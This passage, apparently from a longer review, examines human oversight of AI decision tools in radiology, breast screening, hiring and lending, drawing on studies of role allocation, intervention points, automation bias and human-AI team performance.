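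The study is small, and each role comes mostly from one field, so the differences between the roles may partly be differences between medicine, banking and management. The researchers did not interview customers, system designers or the executives who introduced the systems, so they may have missed, for example, an exception procedure that a bank's branch staff did not know about. Such a procedure would not have helped the staff or their customers.

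### How duties get lost

Two people can be assigned the same check to catch more errors. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) calculates that if one person finds 70 per cent of the errors and a second, equally skilled person works independently, together they should find 1 − 0.3², or 91 per cent. But people who know that someone else is also checking may make less effort, which psychologists call social loafing.

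*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments in which participants cross-checked an automated system alongside other tasks, either alone or with a partner. When participants with a partner expected only the team's performance to count, they checked less and found 25 per cent fewer failures than those working alone, so two people together did no better than one. When they expected feedback on their individual performance, they checked about as much as those working alone, and the pairs did better.

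Cymek tested pairs who searched 320 images for the letter E, one person after the other. The letter appeared in only a tenth of the images. When the second person could not see the first person's marks, neither reduced their effort, and pairs found about 71 per cent of the targets, compared with 40 per cent for people working alone. In another experiment, the second person saw marks that supposedly came from the first and spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for the first person. People working alone took 7.6 seconds, so part of this gap may come from extra effort by the first person. The pairs still found more targets than people working alone.

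These were laboratory tasks with about 20 people or pairs in each group, and missing a letter caused no harm. The results still suggest that a second reviewer is most useful if she forms her view before seeing the first result and if the organisation can tell who checked what, but a second signature on the same form does not ensure either condition.

A provider can also disclaim a duty by calling its product "support". *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, published by Becker's, quotes a spokesperson for Optum, a UnitedHealth company, who denied that the technology makes coverage decisions and said that qualified physicians determine medical necessity. Optum calls nH Predict a care-support tool that helps guide recovery planning. This may be accurate, and the US District Court for the District of Minnesota left the question for a later stage, but the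 label describes an intended use and doesn't show whether staff could depart from a prediction without getting into trouble. The court's order covers documents that bear on this, including those on the performance evaluations and pay of the care coordinators and medical directors who made recommendations.

"Support" also implies that someone receives it. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) describes Derek Mobley, who applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening platform. He was rejected for all of them, often within minutes and frequently before anyone at the employer had opened his file. He sued Workday rather than the employers. The law firm FMG Law thinks a June 2026 ruling shows that courts may be reluctant to excuse a provider just because it does not make the final hiring decision. Whatever the courts decide about liability, an employer cannot have overseen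 a rejection if none of its staff had opened the file.

Thresholds are easy to neglect because they look like technical settings. A hospital may assume that the provider's default suits its patients, while the provider expects the hospital to adjust it. The radiologists see only the resulting flags. Each may think the threshold is someone else's job, so nobody compares the missed bleeds with the false alarms. In the head-CT example, recalibration falls under systemic oversight, but that role includes senior radiologists, safety teams and system designers, so the hospital still has to choose which of them is responsible for it.

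### A usable allocation of roles

Lee and colleagues suggest that organisations settle three questions before they introduce a system: where it will sit in the chain of decisions, who will be accountable for its outputs, and what those people will need. The answers have to become specific enough for someone on a night shift to use. For the head-CT system, a hospital could write the following, with a name and a telephone number for each role:

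| Duty | Responsible person | What this person may do | Cover during absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check each scan | Reporting radiologist | Disregard the output, move a scan up the list, ask for a second opinion | On-call radiologist |
| Set the threshold | Head of CT | Change it after consulting the safety officer, and record why | Named deputy |
| Monitor patterns | Safety officer | See all discrepancy reports and override figures, and request any scan | Second safety officer |
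| Stop the system | Duty consultant | Switch it off for the whole department without asking anyone | Next consultant on the rota |
| Inform others | Consultant who stopped it | Tell the radiologists, emergency department, digital team and provider during the same shift | Consultant taking over the shift |
| Restart the system | Clinical lead | Approve its return once the safety officer has reviewed the fault | Deputy clinical lead |
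| Review complaints | Radiologist who did not report the scan | Correct the report and refer the case to the safety officer | Radiologist from another hospital |

Only one person on each shift, the consultant, has the right to stop the system, which avoids the uncertainty in the hiring example. Other staff can ask the consultant to stop it. The department then loses the system's correct warnings too, so the consultant needs a fallback, such as reading all emergency head scans in order of arrival. A small hospital may have to give several of these duties to the same person, but it should avoid having a radiologist review complaints about her own reports, since she is likely to repeat her reasoning.

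Hospitals need to take particular care when another organisation provides cover. Gaube and colleagues note that hospitals may outsource night-time reporting to companies that use different AI systems. The contract would then have to state which system the company uses, who at the company may override or stop it, and whom at the hospital the company's radiologists tell when they find an error. Otherwise the hospital's safety officer could study the daytime system for months without learning that the night-time system misses small bleeds.

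## At which points is the outcome settled, and who can still change it?

A hospital or employer can assign a person to every duty and still find that cases reach her too late to change. Following one process from start to finish helps show where this happens. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, did this for a municipality that was considering a commercial AI recruitment tool. They worked with an auditing firm that assessed the tool before the municipality introduced it, and drew on more than ten hours of interviews with recruiters, hiring managers, technical staff and the provider's representatives. They modelled the municipality's process and the tool as networks of steps that each turn some information into other information, and checked the models with the people involved. They then worked out what would happen to candidates if the municipality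 used the same tool at different points in the process.

### Hiring before the tool

For senior posts, the municipality starts with a requirement profile, which lists the competencies the job needs. A recruiter and the hiring manager separately score each candidate's CV on a four-grade scale, then meet to agree on a shortlist. Shortlisted candidates take a personality test from an outside company and attend a competence-based interview. The recruiter checks references and credentials, and the hiring manager chooses one candidate on the recruiter's recommendation.

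The shortlist meeting is decisive because candidates who aren't on the list go no further. The scores matter less than one might think. The scale is deliberately rough because the recruiter and the manager have both assessed the CVs and bring their own opinions to the meeting. Nobody formally records the reasons for choosing some candidates over others.

The tool first removes candidates who fail a mandatory requirement. The others answer questions in a chat, and rules or language models score each answer separately. The tool combines the weighted scores and gives the recruiter a ranked list, where she can open each candidate's answers and scores. It doesn't use CVs for scoring. The provider and the municipality together write a template that sets the questions, scoring models and weights, so they settle much of the outcome before anyone applies.

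### Three places for the same tool

In the filter version, the tool takes in applications and removes candidates who fail a mandatory requirement. Everyone else goes through the same human process as before, including the separate scoring and the meeting. Brännström and colleagues correctly conclude that AI ranking rejects nobody in this version, but the filter still rejects people before a recruiter has looked at them. If the template requires a particular degree and a candidate has an equivalent one from abroad, the filter could be as decisive for her as the bank's online form was for the man with the severance pay.

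In the scoring version, the tool's scores replace the separate scores given by the recruiter and the hiring manager. The two still meet, but neither has assessed the candidates beforehand, so their discussion naturally starts from the AI ranking. Accepting the ranking takes no effort, while overriding it means reading each candidate's detailed answers. Part of the decision has therefore moved from the meeting to the scoring models. The size of that part depends on how much the two people read, which the diagram can't show.

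In the cut-off version, there is no meeting. Candidates above a threshold in the ranking go on to the personality test and the interview, and the tool rejects the rest without anyone seeing them. The hiring manager still interviews people, compares them and makes the final choice, but only among candidates above the threshold. If 200 people apply and 20 are above it, she has no say about the other 180.

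The hiring manager makes the final selection in all three versions, so an inspector who looked only at that step could not tell them apart. The provider's description of the tool wouldn't help either. *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026), a companion paper on the same assessment, reports that the provider insists the tool only supports recruiters and makes no recruitment decisions. This is a fair description of the scoring version if the recruiters read the answers, but it is hard to reconcile with the cut-off version.

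The provider's own tests found no detectable bias by gender or ethnicity in the most frequently used scoring models. This is reassuring, but how much it matters also depends on where in the hiring process the municipality uses the models. In the filter version, the scores don't affect who gets the job, while in the cut-off version, a small error near the threshold can end an application.

The companion paper applies the same method to the municipality's recruitment for operational jobs with many applicants. Candidates record a video interview, which recruiters assess before matching people to vacancies. The hiring manager takes part only at the beginning and the end. One option was to use the tool as a preliminary filter and then discard its scores. Another was to let it replace the video interview and produce the shortlist. A third was to show recruiters its score next to their own assessment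 of the video.

Showing both assessments adds information and removes nobody, but recruiters had no procedure for cases where the two differed. One recruiter might follow the tool and another her own impression, and a candidate would have difficulty finding out which the decision was based on. Recruiters also could not edit the tool's scores, so one who found a mistake could disregard the score, but the ranking would stay as it was.

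### What each person can find out

Brännström and colleagues define a role by its legitimate questions, structural knowledge and operational access. Legitimate questions cover what a person needs to know to fulfil her duties or exercise her rights, for example whether a hiring manager can justify choosing one candidate over the others. Structural knowledge is what she knows about how the process works, from training or documentation. Operational access is what she can look up about actual cases, in the software or in logs. They compare structural knowledge to a manual and operational access to live gauges, because a person needs the manual to understand the gauges but can't learn their current readings from it.

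A process is transparent to a role if this knowledge and access are enough to answer all of the role's legitimate questions. Brännström and colleagues define "enough" using a branch of logic that treats a question as a set of possible answers. Information settles a question if it leaves exactly one possible answer, and partly settles it if it rules out at least one but leaves several. For example, the tool's design settles whether it uses CVs for scoring, because the only possible answer is no. It doesn't settle whether scoring is automatic, because the design includes three automatic methods and a manual one. To learn which method produced a particular candidate's score, someone needs access to the record of that case.

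Under the framework, a recruiter who can see only some of the steps that might have produced a score can't treat those steps as the explanation, because a hidden step may have overridden them.

The researchers rated 24 questions from five roles as answerable, partly answerable or blocked. These five show how the answers change:

| Question and role | Before the tool, and in the filter version | Scoring version | Cut-off version |
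|---|---|---|---|
| Can I take responsibility for this decision, given how it was reached? (hiring manager) | Yes | Yes from the design, partly for actual cases | No for rejected candidates, at best partly for the others |
| Does this candidate meet the criteria? (recruiter) | Yes | Partly | No for rejected candidates, partly for the others |
| Was I hired, and at what step was I eliminated? (candidate) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
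| Which steps touch personal data, and can we trace it? (HR manager) | Yes | No | No |
| Do the logs show that people followed the designed procedure? (appeals assessor) | No | Partly | Partly |

The hiring manager's question about responsibility depends on several more specific questions, and it gets the lowest rating given to any of them. In the scoring version, she can understand how the process is supposed to work but can only partly establish what happened in a given case. In the cut-off version, she can do neither for the rejected candidates. She would be formally accountable for the appointment but could not say whether the best applicant was among the people she never saw.

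Her "yes" before the tool arrived needs some qualification. She could take responsibility because she had scored the CVs herself and attended the meeting, but other people had little means of checking her decision. An HR manager could not have learned from the records how she reached it. Brännström and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager who lets his friends through more easily. On a diagram of the official process, a friend would look like any other candidate who had passed the meeting.

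### The hidden human scorers

The assessment also found that the provider sent the answers of a minority of candidates to outsourced human evaluators, who scored them instead of the AI models. The system documentation described when this happened, but the output did not show the municipality's recruiters which candidates had been scored by people.

The two kinds of scoring use different information. The models score each answer by itself, after a translation step that removes some of the grammar and spelling mistakes. The human evaluators read the whole interview, so an early answer can influence how they judge a later one, and they see more clues to a candidate's background. Two candidates with the same score may have been assessed quite differently. The provider's risk management did not fully cover human scoring, and the bias tests with reassuring results were tests of the models.

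Candidates also misunderstood how they were scored. The companion paper reports that they knew AI would interview and evaluate them, but not that a person might score them. They also tended to think the chat partner was judging them, but it only collected their answers, which separate models scored afterwards.

Brännström and colleagues describe how this could affect an appeal. Suppose a rejected candidate gave hostile replies to questions 3 and 4 and received zero for both. Her answers to questions 5 to 20 were very competent but all received low scores. The appeals assessor knows that the tool should score each answer independently, so she can see from the scores that something is wrong. The low scores could come from a human evaluator annoyed by the hostile replies or from a fault in the scoring models. The assessor can't tell which, because she has no access to the scoring route or to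 the models' internal logic. The candidate remembers the conversation but can't explain the result either.

The hidden route also meant that the HR manager could no longer trace personal data, although someone at the provider knew who had scored each candidate. After the assessment, the provider had to disclose which candidates its human evaluators had scored. One additional field in the output would help the recruiter, the HR manager and the appeals assessor.

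### When the tool leaves better records

Before the AI tool was introduced, meetings left little more than personal notes and rough scores, so neither the HR manager nor the appeals assessor could use records to reconstruct a decision or check that people had followed the procedure. In the scoring version, both can partly do this because the tool stores the questions, answers and scores. An organisation that objects to an AI tool because it is opaque should therefore compare it with its existing human process, which may leave a poorer record.

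However, much of the improvement comes from writing things down, which doesn't require AI. After the assessment, the municipality introduced new logging routines for its informal decisions. Three months later, staff told the researchers that it had also added formal checkpoints to the hiring process. A better record also doesn't restore the human judgement that the cut-off version removes. It may show clearly that the tool rejected a candidate who scored 61 when the threshold was 62, but nobody can say whether she would have been good at the job.

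These ratings are structural judgements about one planned deployment. The municipality had not yet used the tool, so nobody measured how often recruiters would overrule the ranking or whether the people hired would be better or worse. The researchers chose the questions to illustrate their method and used the professional duties that staff described as a stand-in for a full legal analysis. Brännström co-owns the auditing firm, which was paid for the assessment but not for the research. The analysis is most convincing where it follows directly from the design. If no step brings a rejected candidate to a person, even a diligent hiring manager will not notice her. The analysis is weaker on the scoring version, where the outcome depends on how people behave.

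### Kinds of intervention

A person who has all the information she needs may still be unable to change anything. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) sorts interventions in AI-based decisions into six levels by the mental effort they require. The easiest is to reject an output and let the system resume later, for example when new information arrives. The next two are changing the decision in the current case and changing the data, threshold or rule behind it. The last three are experimenting with a change to see what it does, changing how the system treats a type of future case, and influencing several connected cases while watching for side effects. Herrmann derived this order from a psychological theory of how people plan their actions and did not test it empirically.

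The number of cases an intervention affects is at least as important for an organisation. A recruiter who puts a low-ranked candidate on the shortlist corrects one output, while lowering the cut-off brings back a group of candidates, including people who would never have complained. Like the threshold for the head scans, the cut-off therefore needs an owner who sees the figures for many cases.

A system can let users test a threshold before they rely on it. Herrmann describes a plant operator who receives a warning that a pump is about to fail because its pressure fluctuates. She doubts the warning and considers raising the threshold for tolerable fluctuations. She can first go back to earlier cases in which a pump was failing and check whether the system would still have warned her at the higher threshold. The municipality's tool had no comparable function. Nobody could change an answer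 and rerun the scoring, although that would have been the most direct way to tell a candidate what would have improved her result.

Halting a case and suspending the tool are also easy to confuse. A recruiter halts a case if she holds back one rejection letter until a colleague has read the interview, while the tool keeps working for everyone else. Suspending the tool affects every vacancy, and staff have to go back to scoring CVs by hand.

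Herrmann warns that people forget to end a suspension. Emergency brake assistants in trucks sometimes brake unnecessarily when a car joins the motorway close in front, so some drivers switch the assistant off. Occasionally they forget to switch it back on, which increases the risk of a serious accident. Herrmann proposes a button that pauses the assistant for a set time, after which it resumes and signals that it is back on. This makes sense for a brake assistant that usually works. But if a municipality suspects that its tool discriminates against a group of candidates, the tool should stay off until someone has investigated, rather than restart on a timer.

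A person who can't deal with a problem can escalate it, as the radiologist does when she reports a missed bleed to the safety officer. In recruitment, escalation helps the current candidate only if her application is held until someone replies. If the rejection goes out automatically that evening, escalation may help only later applicants, by improving the system.

Some outcomes can be undone. Herrmann wants users to be able to reverse both the system's actions and their own changes. In recruitment, reversing a mistaken rejection is fairly simple while the vacancy is open, since the municipality can still invite the candidate. Once someone else has signed the contract, a successful appeal may correct the record but usually won't give the candidate that job. The last useful point to intervene therefore often comes before the deadline for complaints.

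Repeated corrections should lead to a permanent change. Herrmann's example is an office coffee machine on which each person can add water for a single cup. If almost everyone does so, someone should change the preset amount. Similarly, if recruiters keep rescuing candidates with foreign degrees, the municipality should change the template instead of relying on recruiters to notice every case. It can do this only if it records the corrections.

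### Capability and feasibility

Gaube and colleagues build on the conditions of Sterz and colleagues and name two preconditions for a successful intervention. The first, oversight capability, covers the overseer's authority, skills, willingness to act, understanding of the situation, and coordination with others who share the responsibility. The second, intervention feasibility, requires an available action that addresses the risk in the current situation. Feasibility also depends on how often the action is needed, how much effort and money it takes, how urgent the matter is, what harm a wrong intervention could do, and what the organisation's rules allow.

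The recruitment case shows why it is useful to keep these apart. In the scoring version, an experienced recruiter with full authority may have the skill to correct the ranking, but doing so is hardly feasible if she has to read 20 answers from each of 300 candidates to find the mistakes. In the cut-off version, she can't correct the rejection of a candidate she never sees, however capable she is. More training would not solve either problem.

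People may also be able to intervene but lack the skill to do it well. A new recruiter might be able to move any candidate up with one click but not know which answers indicate competence. Others know what is wrong but are afraid to act. Herrmann expects that many employees will dare to reject an AI result only if their organisation protects or even encourages such decisions. He acknowledges that nobody has yet built an interface offering all the kinds of intervention he describes, which makes it difficult to test whether one would help.

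### Breast screening with one or two readers

Breast screening offers better evidence on where to place human judgement, because researchers have tried several arrangements on very large numbers of women. In standard double reading, two radiologists examine every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial used AI to decide which mammograms needed two readers. The software scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also helped radiologists detect suspicious findings.

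Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard reading. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and that the screen-reading workload fell by 44.2 per cent.

The trial's primary outcome was the rate of interval cancers, because finding more cancers at screening does not prove that radiologists miss fewer dangerous ones. Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without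 it, a ratio of 0.88 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent, and it did. It did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes a ratio of 1, which would mean no difference.

Screening with AI support detected 80.5 per cent of the cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent with standard reading, a statistically significant difference. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who received a negative result, was 98.5 per cent in both groups. AI support reduced the radiologists' reading without any measured loss of accuracy. The trial tested the whole arrangement, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from choosing one or two readers and how much from the help with detection.

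Unlike the recruitment cut-off, the MASAI rule reduces human attention to low-scoring cases without removing it, because a radiologist still reads every mammogram and can recall the woman for further tests. But a woman whose cancer gets a low score loses the second reader who might have found it.

How often this happens depends on the software version. The retrospective comparison of versions found that version 1.7, which MASAI used, gave the highest score to 87.1 per cent of the cancers that radiologists had detected at screening, while version 2.1 gave it to 93.5 per cent. Both versions gave it to about 45 per cent of interval cancers. Installing an update could therefore change which women get a second reader, even if the clinic keeps the same reading rule.

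The review *Augmentation or erosion?* also describes an intermediate check on the MASAI arrangement as a whole, in which the investigators analysed safety after the first 80,033 participants. Detection was 6.1 per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without it. The difference was not quite statistically significant, but the purpose at that stage was to make sure detection had not fallen. An employer could plan a similar check before extending a recruitment tool to all its vacancies.

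### An alert after the radiologist's own reading

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the German PRAIM study, which followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and if either found it suspicious, a consensus conference discussed it. The 119 radiologists could choose for each examination whether to use a viewer with AI support. The AI group was the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist had used that viewer.

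The viewer had two AI functions. One put a "normal" tag on examinations that the software rated very unlikely to show cancer, and the radiologists could see this tag in their worklist before they started reading. The other was a safety net for highly suspicious examinations. It showed an alert and marked the suspicious region only after a radiologist had read the images and judged them unsuspicious. The radiologist then had to decide whether to change her assessment.

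The software classified 3,959 examinations in the AI group as highly suspicious. In 2,233 of these, a radiologist judged the images unsuspicious and then saw the alert. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of these alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues think the radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, although the second reader might have caught some. It is not yet clear how many of the rejected alerts were also right. The researchers plan to investigate this after two to three years of follow-up.

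This is a well-placed intervention point because the radiologist forms her own opinion first, the alert interrupts her only when she and the software disagree, and the woman has not yet received a result. Eisemann and colleagues expect this order to limit automation bias, but testing this would take experiments that vary whether the radiologist or the software judges first. They suspect that the "normal" tag increases this bias, making radiologists less likely to recall a healthy woman because the software has already classified her images as normal. Radiologists still disagreed with the tag, sending 8,032 tagged examinations in the AI group to the consensus conference and finding 20 cancers among them.

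Overall, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, after statistical adjustment. The recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 in the control group, a difference that may be due to chance. PRAIM is weaker evidence than MASAI because it did not assign women at random. Some radiologists read the examinations tagged as normal in the AI viewer and then switched to other software for the rest, so the control group contained more of the difficult cases. The researchers had to change their planned analysis to correct for this. Staff of Vara, the company that provides the software, also co-wrote the paper.

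*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another arrangement, used in the ScreenTrustCAD study. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI result. If the software's risk score exceeded a set level, the case went to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had selected it. The software could therefore add cases to the discussion but not remove them. A municipality could similarly let its tool add candidates to those the recruiter and the manager had chosen for the shortlist meeting.

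### The case for letting AI reject alone

PRAIM also provides the best argument against requiring a human at every decisive point. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the 56.7 per cent of examinations tagged as normal. The 20 cancers that radiologists found among them would have been missed at that screening. Even so, the AI group's detection rate would have been 16.7 per cent higher than the control group's, and its recall rate 15 per cent lower. Leaving those examinations unread is close to the cut-off version in recruitment, and on these figures it looks like a good policy.

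The calculation is hypothetical, and radiologists might read the remaining images differently if they knew that all of them were doubtful. But the main reason not to apply the result to hiring is that screening programmes eventually find out about many of their mistakes. A missed cancer that grows usually leads to a diagnosis, so researchers can count and compare these cases. If the municipality's tool rejects a candidate who would have been excellent, she takes a job elsewhere and nobody at the municipality learns of the mistake. Before relying on a cut-off, the municipality could send a random sample of the candidates below it to the shortlist meeting, without telling the participants which candidates these are, and see how many the participants would invite.

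## Can professionals recognise when the AI is wrong?

A reviewer who receives a case in time can correct it only if she realises that something is wrong. Gaube and colleagues treat this as a signal detection problem. An overseer looks for cues that the system is not working properly and intervenes once they add up to enough evidence. Each cue must be available to her, and she must notice it and interpret it correctly.

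The case of the man with the missed head bleed shows how each of these can fail. Suppose the provider's latest update made the software worse at finding small bleeds. If only the hospital's IT department knows about the update, the cue isn't available to the radiologist. If a message about it appears on her screen among 30 others, she may not notice it. Poor interfaces and a lack of time or training make this more likely. Or she may notice a cue but misread it, for example by deciding that a faint bright spot must be an artefact because the software hasn't marked it and has been right for months. How people interpret cues depends on their experience and prior beliefs, and on how serious they think the consequences of a missed error or a needless intervention would be.

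### Forty heart sounds

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a system gradually fails. Their 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with an AI recommendation for each. The researchers told them the system had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, but had edited the recommendations so that accuracy fell from one block of ten recordings to the next.

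Half the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half answered on their own first, then saw the recommendation and could revise their answer. These first answers were also the baseline for unassisted performance, which didn't change significantly across the four blocks.

| Block | Accuracy of the AI system | Accuracy of participants with its advice |
|---|---|---|
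| 1 | 90% | 81.5% |
| 2 | 60% | Above the system's, below the unassisted baseline |
| 3 | 50% | Above the system's, below the unassisted baseline |
| 4 | 0% | 58.3%, still below the unassisted baseline |

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that oversight succeeds if the human and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the human alone. Participants working with the AI did no better than the AI alone while the system worked well, and they did worse than humans alone once it deteriorated.

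There were only two possible answers and every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so each correct answer there was an override. Participants rejected 58 per cent of the wrong recommendations and followed 42 per cent. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed. Many participants must have overridden several recommendations without concluding that the system was broken. A hospital that relies on its doctors to report a malfunction could therefore remain unaware of it for a long time, even if the doctors correct some of the errors it causes.

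Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice is a form of cognitive forcing, a workflow that makes them think for themselves. Schlicker and colleagues found that it made no difference overall, although they had expected it to help. In the last block, the people who answered first got 52.1 per cent correct, compared with 64.6 per cent in the other group. Their first answers had been more accurate than their final ones, so on balance they gave up correct answers after seeing wrong advice.

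The confidence and trust ratings offer a possible explanation. Participants who answered first became less confident in their own judgement during the experiment, although it remained as accurate as before. Their confidence had dropped by the third block, but their trust in the system didn't drop until the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy led participants to question themselves rather than the AI. If so, they noticed the disagreements but misinterpreted them. Cognitive forcing ensures there are two opinions, but it doesn't help anyone decide which to trust. The German breast-screening study, in which radiologists also judged first, doesn't contradict this, because it tested a working system rather than a failing one.

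The study has considerable limits. Eighteen participants were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced physicians. Experience didn't affect the results, but a moderate effect would be easy to miss with so few physicians. The decline was also much steeper than most real malfunctions, and always in the same order. In the last block, the researchers combined the sound of one recording with the image of another as an extra sign that something was wrong. It is therefore unclear whether the mismatch or the wrong advice mainly produced the results there, although the stable baseline suggests that the mismatch alone did little harm. Participants had no patient to examine and didn't learn the right answers during the procedure.

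### Faulty advice from a language model

Doctors who know how language models fail might be better at spotting the models' errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

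Physicians offered unaltered AI recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, while those offered faulty recommendations in three of the six cases scored 73.3 per cent. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the scores cover all six cases, the difference on the three faulty cases must have been roughly twice as large. About 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so some never saw the errors.

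Everyone in the trial had received the training, so the trial can't show whether the training helped. It also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether faulty advice is worse than none. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study that addresses the second question. In this simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals, incorrect AI recommendations significantly reduced accuracy compared with working without them.

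Experience offers some protection against AI errors, at least in radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists, who believed they were using a new AI product. Its first ten mammogram ratings were all correct, which established its credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. A hospital could hardly rely on experience as a safeguard when even very experienced readers got most of these cases wrong.

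### Hiring and lending with a discriminatory system

In hiring and lending, a recommendation can be an accurate prediction and still be discriminatory. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, gives the full account of the European Commission experiment with Italian and German professionals. The Commission's Joint Research Centre first had 528 members of the public do sums for five minutes and play a game in which they chose how much money to return to a lender. It then trained AI models to predict both results. The "fair" models ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" ones used them and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat.

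In the main experiment, 1,411 HR and banking professionals each chose between two applicants 12 times. They decided alone, with a fair model, or with a generic one, and their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

Professionals followed the generic model as readily as others followed the fair one, even though the researchers had told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how each applicant's gender and nationality affected the grade. Neither group followed its model very closely. Even when the system graded an applicant two points higher, they chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time. But the models still changed who was chosen. Professionals working without AI somewhat favoured women, those with the fair model showed no such preference, and those with the generic model discriminated against women. The generic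 model also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair one didn't reduce nationality bias.

These professionals may have recognised the problem and seen no reason to act. Following either model would have earned most of them more than their own choices did. In later interviews with 13 participants, people described their role as representing their employer and didn't express any willingness to challenge its guidelines. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, they may have lacked fitting intentions rather than epistemic access.

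Gaudeul and colleagues found that professionals overrode the AI partly because of their own preferences for certain kinds of applicant. These preferences influenced decisions about as much with an AI system as without one, so a fair model didn't reduce their effect. A bank would be mistaken to count such overrides as evidence of critical review.

Arithmetic is a poor substitute for real work, and nobody in the experiment had to work with the person they hired. But there is little other evidence. Kaya and Bogers (2026) note that empirical studies comparing the fairness of human, AI and AI-assisted hiring decisions remain scarce.

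### Rejecting advice that is right

Professionals also override systems that are right. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, Playford, Brescacin and colleagues (2026) gave five American cardiologists 200 heart ultrasound examinations. Half showed severe aortic stenosis, a dangerous narrowing of a heart valve. The AI system identified all 100 severe cases. The cardiologists found 79.4 per cent of them alone and 83.8 per cent with the system's help, a difference that may be due to chance. Wherever a cardiologist's accuracy did not improve, the cardiologist had disagreed with the system.

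Most of the missed cases were of a type in which the usual pressure measurement looks less alarming. The cardiologists found 66.4 per cent of these cases alone and 71.7 per cent with the system, a small improvement where they most needed help. They did cut their reading time by about a quarter. One cardiologist who had been certified for more than five years hardly changed, which Playford and colleagues attribute to entrenched habits.

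The cardiologists had some reason to be sceptical, because the system also flagged 18 of 50 moderate cases as probably severe, although Playford and colleagues point out that these patients had signs of heart damage. The researchers also developed the system, and five readers from one hospital are too few to show how cardiologists in general behave. Still, the result suggests that not every failure of oversight comes from excessive trust. Telling these cardiologists to be more critical of AI would probably make their diagnoses worse.

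### Averages over hundreds of experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

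The result depended on who was better at the task. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. Cabrera and colleagues used the same experimental design for different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55 per cent accurate, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. When classifying birds, people were 81 per cent accurate, the AI again 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

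If that is right, oversight becomes harder as systems improve. A reviewer can help a great deal with a mediocre system, but she may add little to one that is better than she is, and may change outputs that were already right.

Most of those experiments predate generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same researchers, repeats the analysis for generative systems, using AI agents to find and evaluate new studies. Its October 2026 run covers 420 papers and finds much the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, so individual entries may contain errors.

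Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it fits the earlier finding, because people who divide the work with AI don't have to judge every output of a system that may outperform them.

These standardised averages don't distinguish fatal errors from harmless ones, so they don't settle whether a hospital should keep its reviewers. Reviewers working with the AI could be slightly less accurate than the AI alone but still safer, if they prevent the few errors that would kill someone.

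### Information that helps

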